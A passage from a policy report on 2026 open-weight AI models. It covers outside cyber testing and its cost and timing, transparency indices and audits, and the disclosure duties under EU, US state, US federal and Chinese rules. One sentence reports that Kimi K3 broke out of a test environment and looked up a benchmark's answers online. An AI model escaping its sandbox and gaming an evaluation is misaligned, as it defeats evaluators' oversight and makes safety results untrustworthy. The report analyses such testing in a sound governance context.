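The government reports support this. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro and ran the models on cloud servers it controlled. It first reproduced some of the developers' benchmark scores to check that it had set the models up correctly. K3 was available only as a hosted service at the time, and the way it was hosted limited the two institutes to a selection of their cyber tests. They based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone.

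Running the tests isn't expensive either. AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at a simulated network attack. At the developers' list prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. K3's list prices are 60% of those for Opus 4.5, so if the discounts for repeated text are similar, one attempt with K3 would cost around $50 and ten about $500. Designing a realistic network and checking the results costs much more, but testers can use the same network for many models.

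Running the model oneself costs more. Moonshot AI recommends 64 accelerators for K3, which would cost about $43,000 a week at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour each. A government institute or a security firm can afford this, but most university groups would find it difficult.

Worst-case testing is harder still, because repeating OpenAI's training on K3 with the same number of tokens would take about 20 times as much computation. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has only about 5 billion. If a million dollars was enough for gpt-oss, K3 would need something like $20 million. The same expense limits attackers, and in this respect a very large open model is safer than a small one. But less ambitious changes cost far less, and a hostile government could afford the full training.

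The timing of these evaluations is a bigger problem than their cost. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after the model's release, but the report gives Z.ai's stock-market value as of July 17, so it must have been finished at least a month after the weights became available. K3's weights had already been public for days or weeks when it broke out of a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

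K3.1 Pro is the most worrying case. AISI published its results about five weeks after the weights came out. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. AISI calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level. On this measure, K3.1 Pro pushed the limits of what freely available models can do, which Moonshot AI had said it wanted to avoid. If the company had waited for these results, it could have reconsidered the release.

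Outside testing after a release can't affect the decision to publish the weights, but it helps defenders learn what to prepare for, other developers learn which precautions failed, and the lab improve its next model.

Staged releases give outsiders a chance to test a model before its weights are public. K3 was available as a service for 11 days before its weights came out, K3.1 Pro for up to 12 and Large 4 for 23. The joint test of K3 shows that two well-prepared institutes can produce useful results within a week of a launch, even with limited access. But customers of a hosted service can normally test only the model as shipped. Until the weights are public, only the developer, or someone it gives the necessary access, can test what an altered copy would do.

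## How much do labs disclose at release, and is it declining?

A yearly index scores companies on disclosure, and an audit from October 2026 scores individual models. Both show that most labs reveal little about how they build their models. Both also found more falls than rises in disclosure, but the evidence for a general decline is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

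A team from Stanford and several other universities has published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. The third edition, which Wan and colleagues released in December 2025, has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. 34 cover the data, computing power and labor used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company deals with misuse.

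The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, each on its flagship model as of May 2025. Seven companies wrote their own reports on the indicators. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two team members independently scored every indicator, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and discussed the rest. The companies could then respond, and their corrections and additions raised scores by almost ten points on average.

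| Company | Flagship model in 2025 | Weights | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | – | 32 |
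| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | – | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | – | 14 |

The five companies with open-weight flagships averaged 50 points for transparency, and the eight with closed flagships averaged 35. IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead. The median score was 32 for the open group and 37 for the closed group, so a typical open-weight developer was no more transparent than a typical closed lab.

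Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article about the results, attributes the differences in scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency. The range supports this, since IBM earned all 34 points for data, compute and other inputs while Mistral earned none. But IBM sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying, and its models are small, so it probably has fewer secrets to protect. Wan and colleagues note that the companies whose models probably used the most compute disclosed the least about their compute.

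Nine of the indicators concern compute. They ask whether the company has disclosed:

1. the compute used in the final training run, in a unit such as FLOP, and how the company measured or estimated it
2. the compute used to build the model, including experiments
3. how long the final run took, both in calendar time and in hours of chip use
4. the number and type of chips
5. who provided the computing power
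6. the energy used in the final run
7. its carbon emissions
8. its water use
9. how the company divides its compute among the teams that build and release the model

Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used for the final run, and they also met the other eight criteria. DeepSeek met four: duration, chips, provider and the division among teams. AI21 Labs and Meta met two each. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI met one each, by saying that they had used their own computers. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI met none.

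Outsiders can sometimes work out information for which a developer got no point. For example, DeepSeek got no credit for final-run compute, although outsiders can calculate it for V3, R1's base model, from other figures DeepSeek published.

No 2026 edition of the index had appeared by early December 2026, so the index covers none of that year's large open-weight models. A 2026 paper by Wan and colleagues in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* describes the 2025 edition. Moonshot AI and MiniMax have never had a score, and Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, did not respond to the researchers' invitation.

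### Why the average fell by 17 points

Companies' mean score on Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The project's website (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) lists the fall first among its key findings, stating that companies "score worse this year". But the researchers had also changed the set of companies, the indicators and how they gathered information.

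About 11 points of the 17-point drop in the mean score came from changes in which companies were scored. Fourteen companies took part in 2024, and nine of them were scored again in 2025. The mean for those nine fell from about 55 to 49. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5 in 2025.

The remaining six points combine large losses and gains at individual companies. Seven of the nine companies lost points, including Mistral with 37, Meta with 29 and OpenAI with 14. The other two, IBM and Writer, gained 31 and 16 points respectively.

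Even these changes reflect more than disclosure, because the researchers had replaced or revised most of the indicators. In the 2025 edition, 55 indicators were new, 36 came from changing, splitting or merging old ones, and only nine were the same as before. Some requirements became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for after pretraining. Other requirements were relaxed, so that companies had to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and a company that lacked a figure could earn the point by saying which supplier had it. Without 2024 scores on the 2025 indicators, nobody can tell whether the revisions made points harder or easier to earn overall.

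The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. This affects scores because companies use the reports to publish new information, which they did for an average of 16.6 indicators each in 2024. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those that didn't.

Part of that gap exists because secretive companies are less likely to write a report. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that anyone can verify, such as whether a company has released weights or published its terms of use. Companies that wrote reports met 4.6 of these on average, compared with 3.5 for the others. This difference is much smaller than the gap in total scores, so writing a report probably raises a company's score a good deal in itself. Mistral and Anthropic wrote reports in 2024 but not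 in 2025.

To find cases in which companies really had become less open, Wan and colleagues compared what they disclosed in the two years on the same subjects. Several had:

- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens) and its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP) in 2024, but neither in 2025.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and then stopped.
- OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems detect misuse, and when the company warns or bans users. The documentation for o3 had little on the subject.
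- Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had done so for earlier Llama models.

Two other examples are less convincing. Mistral lost its point for open weights because the researchers scored Mistral 7B in 2024 and Medium 3, a closed model, in 2025. Mistral 7B's weights remained public. Meta lost its point for hardware because it switched from reporting the number of chips (16,000) to reporting their total running time (7.38 million GPU-hours), which is more useful for estimating compute.

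### The same criteria for successive models

Islam and Zaman's *What Carries Forward?* (2026) avoided the problem of changing indicators by applying the same 24, all from the 2025 index and relevant to pretraining, to 41 entries from 17 model families. An entry is a model or a group of models that the developer documented together. The study relied on technical reports, model cards, published code and other official documents. If a developer had described its data for an older model, the newer model got credit only if its own documents stated that the description still applied.

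They put 27 entries in an open-weight group and 14 in a group they call open source/reproducible, whose developers also provide substantial access to training code and data. The gap between the groups is very large:

| | Open-weight (27 entries) | Reproducible (14 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 24 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Range | 1–10 | 14–18 |
| Entries that met the criterion for: | | |
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
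| Methods of processing the data | 10 | 14 |
| Number and type of chips | 9 | 10 |
| Compute provider | 6 | 11 |
| Duration of the final run | 1 | 1 |
| Compute of the final run | 0 | 2 |
| Training code | 0 | 14 |

The groups' definitions account for some of this gap. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that they used access to code and data both to group the entries and to score them. All 14 reproducible entries got the points for training code and for describing the data well enough to reconstruct it, while no open-weight entry got either. Without these two criteria, the gap shrinks from 10.9 points to 8.9.

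Four criteria about licensed data and data from a company's own users contribute another 3.7 points. A developer can meet them by stating that it used no such data, which is easy when the whole training set is public. That still leaves a gap of about five points. The reproducible group doesn't score well on compute either, averaging 1.7 out of four criteria.

Islam and Zaman looked for a trend by comparing each model with its predecessor in the same family. Scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Newer models met 28 criteria that their predecessors had missed, but missed 38 that their predecessors had met.

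DeepSeek's disclosure scores declined most steadily. Its first three entries scored six points each, and the next three scored five, four and three. V3 no longer got credit for describing how and why DeepSeek processed the data, but it gained a point for hardware. V3.2 lost the hardware point. V4-Flash got credit only for the size of its training data, the stages of training and their objectives.

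A total score can also stay the same while the disclosures behind it change. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three points and lost three others, including the one for final-run compute. Llama 3.1 scored two points more than Llama 2 because Meta explained how it had processed the data. But Meta never again gave as much detail as it had for the first Llama in 2023, when it listed seven data sources and the share of each, from 67% for the web archive Common Crawl to 2% for the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

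### How strong is the evidence for a decline?

The 11 falls and six rises are only weak evidence of a decline. If falls and rises were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still happen about a third of the time. Five of the 11 falls, including three in the DeepSeek family, were by a single point, whereas all six rises were by at least two. Excluding the one-point falls would leave six falls and six rises.

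A single point can depend on how strictly a criterion is read. Meta stated how much compute it used to pretrain Llama 3.1, and the number matches the standard formula, but Islam and Zaman gave no credit because Meta didn't explain how it had measured or estimated it. Only two of 41 entries, OLMo 2 and Cerebras-GPT, met the criterion for final-run compute. That finding is accurate under this strict reading, but it understates how much the documents disclose.

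Islam and Zaman also used ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6, to collect evidence and propose scores. One of them then checked every decision against the sources, and the other checked them all again. The second person could see what the first had decided, which makes agreement more likely and leaves no measure of how often they would have disagreed working separately. The two scorers for the 2025 index disagreed on about one decision in ten. At that rate, about 100 of Islam and Zaman's 984 decisions would be open to dispute, more than the 66 gains and losses on which the trend depends.

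An experiment by the index team gives another reason for caution. For the six companies that hadn't submitted reports, Wan and colleagues compared their AI agent's findings with those of people. The agent did well overall, but on data, compute and other inputs, it missed information on as many as eight indicators per company and found extra information on at most one. GPT-5.6 is much newer than the Claude 4 model behind that agent, and Islam and Zaman checked GPT-5.6's work. Still, a reviewer who starts from a list of evidence can easily overlook what isn't on it. Such errors would make scores too low in general, but wouldn't necessarily create a downward trend.

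The timing of the audit could create an apparent decline. Islam and Zaman scored the documents available in 2026, not those available at each model's release, so developers had had more time to add information about older models. Some comparisons also pair a model with one that isn't really its successor. For example, one of the largest falls in score is from Microsoft's Phi-4 to Phi-4-mini multimodal, a small offshoot of it.

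The audit also casts some doubt on Mistral's 37-point fall in the index. Mistral earned 15 points in the 2024 index for disclosures about data, compute and other inputs, when its flagship was Mistral 7B. Islam and Zaman gave the same model one point out of 24. The two sets of indicators differ, but many of Mistral's 15 points probably came from the report it wrote for the index. If so, the documents that users see when they download a model have changed much less than Mistral's score.

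### What developers published with the 2026 models

The table shows what is known about six of the main open-weight models of 2026 and, for comparison, Ai2's fully open OLMo 3 from 2025. "Not on card" means the developer left the item out of the model card. A dash means this report makes no claim about whether the developer disclosed the item.

| Model | Total / active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Training hardware | Training energy | Developer's safety tests | License |
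|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T / 104B | Not on card | Not on card | Not on card | Not on card | Cyber tests, in the technical report | Own license; limits large hosting companies |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T / same design as K3 | – | – | – | – | Test of exploiting software flaws, with and without cuts to the training data | Own license |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6T / 49B | More than 32T | – | – | – | – | – |
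| Mistral Large 4 | 1T / 52B | – | – | 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs | No figure in the documentation | Cyber-defense test; early testing by governments and companies | Own license; hosting companies need permission |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1T / 55B | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | – | – | – | – | – | No results on cyber skills, safeguards or hijacking | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 32B / 32B | Published, with the data itself | 1.49 million GPU-hours, including the 7B model | Nvidia H100s | 1.95 GWh, including the 7B model | – | Anyone may use, change and share it |

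Ai2's figures for GPU-hours and energy come from its 2026 environmental study, so some of the information in the last row was not available at release. The figures also show a limit of the audit, which gave OLMo 3 no credit for final-run compute even though Ai2 has now published more about how it used its chips than almost any other developer.

In its model card for K3, Moonshot AI gives results on 45 benchmarks, explains in notes how it ran many of them, and lists the model's dimensions, including the width of a single expert. It names the chips it used for some coding tests (Nvidia's H20), but not the ones it used for training. The card contains no safety results. The closest thing is a note about an in-house coding benchmark that includes security tasks, where Moonshot AI reports how many of the 80 tasks three American models refused or passed to a fallback, but doesn't give a number for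 K3.

Moonshot AI used to disclose more about its data, giving token counts in its reports on *Kimi K2* and *Kimi K2.5*. In its K3 launch post, which has no token count, the company promised further details on training in the technical report, but the report's abstract has no token count either.

According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), Moonshot AI also released software with K3, including fast code for the attention computations, a library for communication between chips in mixture-of-experts models, and tools for running large numbers of agents. Other developers can use this software to build and run their own models, but it doesn't help anyone work out how much compute K3 took.

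Mistral, by contrast, has become more open since the index scored Medium 3. It has again released the weights of its flagship, Large 4, stated the number and type of chips used to train it, and trained it in its own data centers. Large 4 would probably earn two of the nine compute points, while Medium 3 earned none. But a token count would narrow down the model's training compute more than either disclosure does.

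## What disclosure does the law require?

Laws in force in late 2026 require many developers to record figures that are missing from their model cards, but rarely to publish them. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act usually requires a company that offers a large model in Europe to record the model's parameter count, training compute, training time and energy use. Regulators can ask for these records, but the public has no right to see them.

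### The four duties in Article 53

The Act's term for a large language model is a "general-purpose AI model", one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Developers of such models have four duties under the Act, set out on the European Commission's *Article 53* page:

1. They must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, or to national authorities on request.
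2. They must give information to companies that build products on the model.
3. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. They must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

Only the last of these requires a developer to tell the public anything about the model. In the AI Office's July 2025 template for the summary, developers list the main sources of data and the most heavily used websites. They give the amount of text only as a range, and the highest range is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Kimi K2, with 15.5 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with more than 32 trillion, both fall into that range. A developer can therefore fill in the template correctly without giving outsiders enough information to calculate the model's training compute.

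Annex XI, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the technical documentation to include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the number of data points used in training, the compute and training time, and the model's energy consumption. A developer that hasn't measured the energy may estimate it from the compute. Annex XII has a shorter list for companies that build on the model. They get the parameter count, the license, the formats the model accepts and some information about the data, but nothing on compute or energy.

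### Who sees which figure

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns the two annexes into a form. The transparency chapter is the work of a group led by Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*; Rishi Bommasani is also one of the researchers behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Their Model Documentation Form specifies who gets each item and how precise it must be:

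| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | At least two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Size of the training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | – |
| Training time | Calendar days, and days of use for each type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months | – |
| Training compute | FLOP, at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | – |
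| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours, at least two significant figures | Same as the AI Office | – |
| Compute for a sample task after training | FLOP, at least two significant figures | Same as the AI Office | – |

The highest range for parameters is "more than 1T", so a company reading the form couldn't tell Kimi K3 from Amazon's Ergo by size. For open-weight models this hardly matters, because anyone can count the parameters in the files. Nobody can determine the token count, training time, compute or energy from the weights, and companies that build on the model don't get any of these figures.

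Even the AI Office doesn't receive the form automatically. It has to request the information, give a legal basis and a purpose, and ask only for the items it strictly needs. It must then keep the answers confidential. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information, but they can decide against it.

The form has no entries for carbon emissions, water or the compute used in failed experiments. A developer may also write "N/A" for energy if it can't make an estimate because a hardware or cloud supplier withheld essential information, but it should state what is missing.

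### The two compute thresholds

The Act doesn't specify how large a model has to be to count as general-purpose. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission set an indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP of training compute for models that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The draft had proposed 10²², according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of the small models used to set the draft figure were academic projects that the law wasn't meant to cover. The Stack reported that when the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might be.

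The 10²³ FLOP threshold is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP just to play chess or transcribe speech doesn't qualify, but an unusually versatile model below the threshold can.

The Act itself sets the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks found, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though protecting the weights does little once they have been published. The technical documentation must describe the safety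 tests and their results in detail, and these details also go to the regulator.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that a model will reach it. Labs allocate their chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run starts. A notification can therefore be due months before the public hears of the model. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it.

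The developer can argue in its notification that the model is too weak to pose systemic risk, for example by submitting benchmark results. Moonshot AI could point out that K3 trailed the best closed models at launch. But the developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safety measures don't support the argument, because the Commission treats them as ways to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

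### Which computation counts toward 10²⁵

The Commission's total includes more than the final training run but less than all development compute. Developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the training of any earlier model whose weights the new one started from. If a lab uses a model to generate private training text, it must also count the compute used to generate text it discards. For example, a lab that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

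Developers can leave out:

- safety tests and other evaluations
- experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something
- failed attempts at generating data
- the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of teacher models used in distillation

The last item matters for K3 because Moonshot AI trained nine teacher models and distilled them into the released model. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the teachers doesn't count. It would have counted if Moonshot AI had combined the teachers by averaging their weights. Both methods transfer skills from the teachers to the final model, so it is hard to see why the law should treat them so differently.

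The guidelines also treat everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of the same model. Since K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training in the later stages, the two are probably legally one model. Moonshot AI would have to add the new compute to K3's total and update the existing documentation. A model just under the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at release could also cross it later if its developer trains it further.

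An outside company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties for its modification if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If K3's pretraining took 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a company that knew this could train K3 on about 11 trillion more tokens before reaching the limit. A company that had to use the default would reach it after about 5 trillion. Few companies will ever train K3 that much, but one that did could take on a developer's duties sooner if the lab hadn't disclosed its training compute.

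### The open-source exemption

The Act exempts developers of some open models from the first two duties in Article 53, which are to draw up technical documentation and to provide information to other companies. Those outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. All developers of these models still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data because, as the Commission points out, a free license doesn't necessarily reveal much about copyright compliance or the training data.

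To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The license has to let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A developer may require credit, or require others to share modified versions under the same terms. It may also ban uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate. According to the guidelines, a license doesn't qualify if it:

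- allows only research or non-commercial use
- forbids redistribution
- requires an additional license above a certain number of users
- requires a separate commercial license for particular uses

The developer can't charge for the model either. Free academic use combined with paid commercial use counts as charging, and so does offering the model only on a website that shows advertisements. The developer can still sell optional support.

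The license test is about as strict as the Open Source Initiative's definition, but the exemption requires no training code and much less information about data. Mistral, for example, released Mistral Large 3 under an Apache 2.0 license without describing its training data. If Mistral trained the model on fewer than about 41 trillion tokens and did little reinforcement learning, the training compute was below 10²⁵ FLOP and the model probably qualifies for the exemption. In that case, Mistral wouldn't have to record the training compute for anyone.

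Lawmakers justified the exemption by arguing that models with public weights, architecture and usage information are already highly transparent. In the 2025 transparency index, however, the typical open-weight developer disclosed no more than the typical closed lab. Publishing weights makes a finished model easier to study, but the documentation that the exemption waives is mostly about how the developer made it.

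The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The Commission holds that a free license is not enough to excuse their developers from these duties. That seems right, since the license doesn't affect what a model can do.

### Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 under the EU rules

The table applies the rules to the two models. The Commission hasn't published a ruling on either, so most of the answers are inferences. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

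| Question | Kimi K3 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a general-purpose model? | Yes | Yes |
| Did training take more than 10²⁵ FLOP? | Almost certainly; inferred from active parameters and a likely token count | Probably; inferred from the chips and training time |
| Does the license qualify for the exemption? | No; inferred from the guidelines | No; inferred from the guidelines |
| Must the developer document compute and energy? | Yes, because the license doesn't qualify | Yes, because the license doesn't qualify |
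| Must it notify the Commission and manage systemic risks? | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Must it publish a summary of the training data? | Yes | Yes |

Whether the documentation requirements apply doesn't depend on the compute estimates. Both licenses require hosting companies (only the larger ones, in K3's case) to get separate permission for commercial use. This closely resembles the Commission's examples of restrictions that disqualify a license. The rule that large products must display the name "Kimi K3" might be acceptable on its own, as a way of giving credit.

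The Act covers anyone who makes a model available in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. One of the Commission's examples of this is uploading a model to a public site from which Europeans can download it. The company that uploads the model, rather than the site, is responsible for it. The Act therefore covers Moonshot AI, which also needs a representative in the EU because it is a Chinese company. Mistral doesn't need one because it is French.

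Large 4's training compute is close enough to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold that the details of the count could determine whether the model exceeds it. With the Commission's 30% margin of error, a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used slightly more than 10²⁵. The total also includes Mistral's three weeks of extra reinforcement learning after the preview.

### Enforcement since August 2026

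The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission couldn't enforce the duties until August 2, 2026, six days after K3's weights came out. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

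The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement of the EU AI Act began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24 and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions.

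The requests were mostly about security and copyright. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. She didn't name the companies that received requests, but more than 30 were asked about copyright. Euractiv had found earlier that many labs' summaries, the only disclosure that the law requires them to make in public, lacked detail or were missing.

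In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For an open-weight model, a recall could stop the developer from distributing it and perhaps lead European hosting companies to drop it, but it couldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

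Companies that build on a model can now complain to the AI Office through a special channel if they think the developer hasn't met its duties. This may be the most practical way for a European company using K3 to get the information it is owed.

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Mistral, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai, Meta and Nvidia weren't on the list, so most developers of the largest open-weight models have not committed to using the form. These developers have the same legal duties as the signatories but must show compliance another way, and the Commission has warned that they may get more requests for information.

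The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendment postponed the rules for many high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 or August 2028 but left developers' duties under Article 53 unchanged. None of the eight main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) affects what a developer must disclose about a model. The AI Office did gain more power over products that a developer builds on its own model, and clearer inspection powers.

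### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety information, but it covers far fewer models than the EU's rules. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer releasing such a model must publish a report with its release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Anyone developing such a model must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

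Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and each of their release reports must summarize the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require anyone to publish a parameter count, training compute or energy use, so a developer can comply fully without readers knowing whether its model was above the threshold.

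K3 would have reached SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only with about 160 trillion training tokens, five times the assumed 32 trillion. The highest estimate for Mistral Large 4, 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is also well below the threshold, so SB 53 almost certainly covers neither model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is even further below it, at an estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the law was written for companies like OpenAI.

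Another California law, AB 2013, is closer to the EU's requirement for a training-data summary. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI systems available in the state to publish a general description of their training data, including the number of data points, which they may give as a broad range. The law has no compute threshold, so it can apply to much smaller models.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It is due to take effect in January 2027. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and revenue limit, and it requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Like California, New York doesn't require developers to publish compute or energy figures.

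### US federal policy

The federal government briefly had a compute-based reporting rule of its own. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report to the Commerce Department any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of its safety tests. These reports weren't public. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged the release of open-weight models. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

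Since then, federal policy has relied on government testing, such as CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models, and on voluntary promises. Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might check a company's compute figures, but neither step requires the company to publish them. Some of the six companies have released open-weight models, but other companies made K3, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Mistral Large 4.

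### China's filing rules

China regulates AI services offered to the public more than the models themselves. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file information about its algorithms with the authorities before launch. Under technical requirements introduced for these filings in 2024, the company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. Many of the questions concern content that China bans, such as material that undermines state power.

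The same rules let officials ask for the source, size and type of a model's training data and an explanation of how its algorithm works. As in the EU, this information goes to the government. The public lists of approved services mainly give each service's name, company, region and date, and contain no compute or energy figures.

These rules clearly cover Moonshot AI's chatbot. They probably don't cover uploading weights to Hugging Face, because they exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in China.

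### Is compute a good way to decide who must disclose?

In a 2024 paper, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who has led research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed threshold will soon apply to the wrong models. Better data, better training methods and longer reasoning can make a model more capable without much extra training compute.

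Progress since then has mostly supported this. EU negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given level of performance has kept halving every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for earlier years, a developer could now match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP at that time using about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

A more direct example is Moonshot AI's test of exploiting software flaws, in which DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. If V4.1-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, like V4-Flash, it would have needed almost 130 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is probably below the threshold. K3 is almost certainly above it. The test was small, but the gap is large enough that V4.1-Flash seems to be the more dangerous of the two in this respect, despite probably being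 below the threshold.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two governance researchers, defended compute thresholds in another 2024 paper. They accept that compute is a crude measure of risk but argue that it is useful as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A developer can calculate it cheaply and knows roughly what it will be before training begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. The threshold also spares most small companies and universities, which can't afford that much compute.

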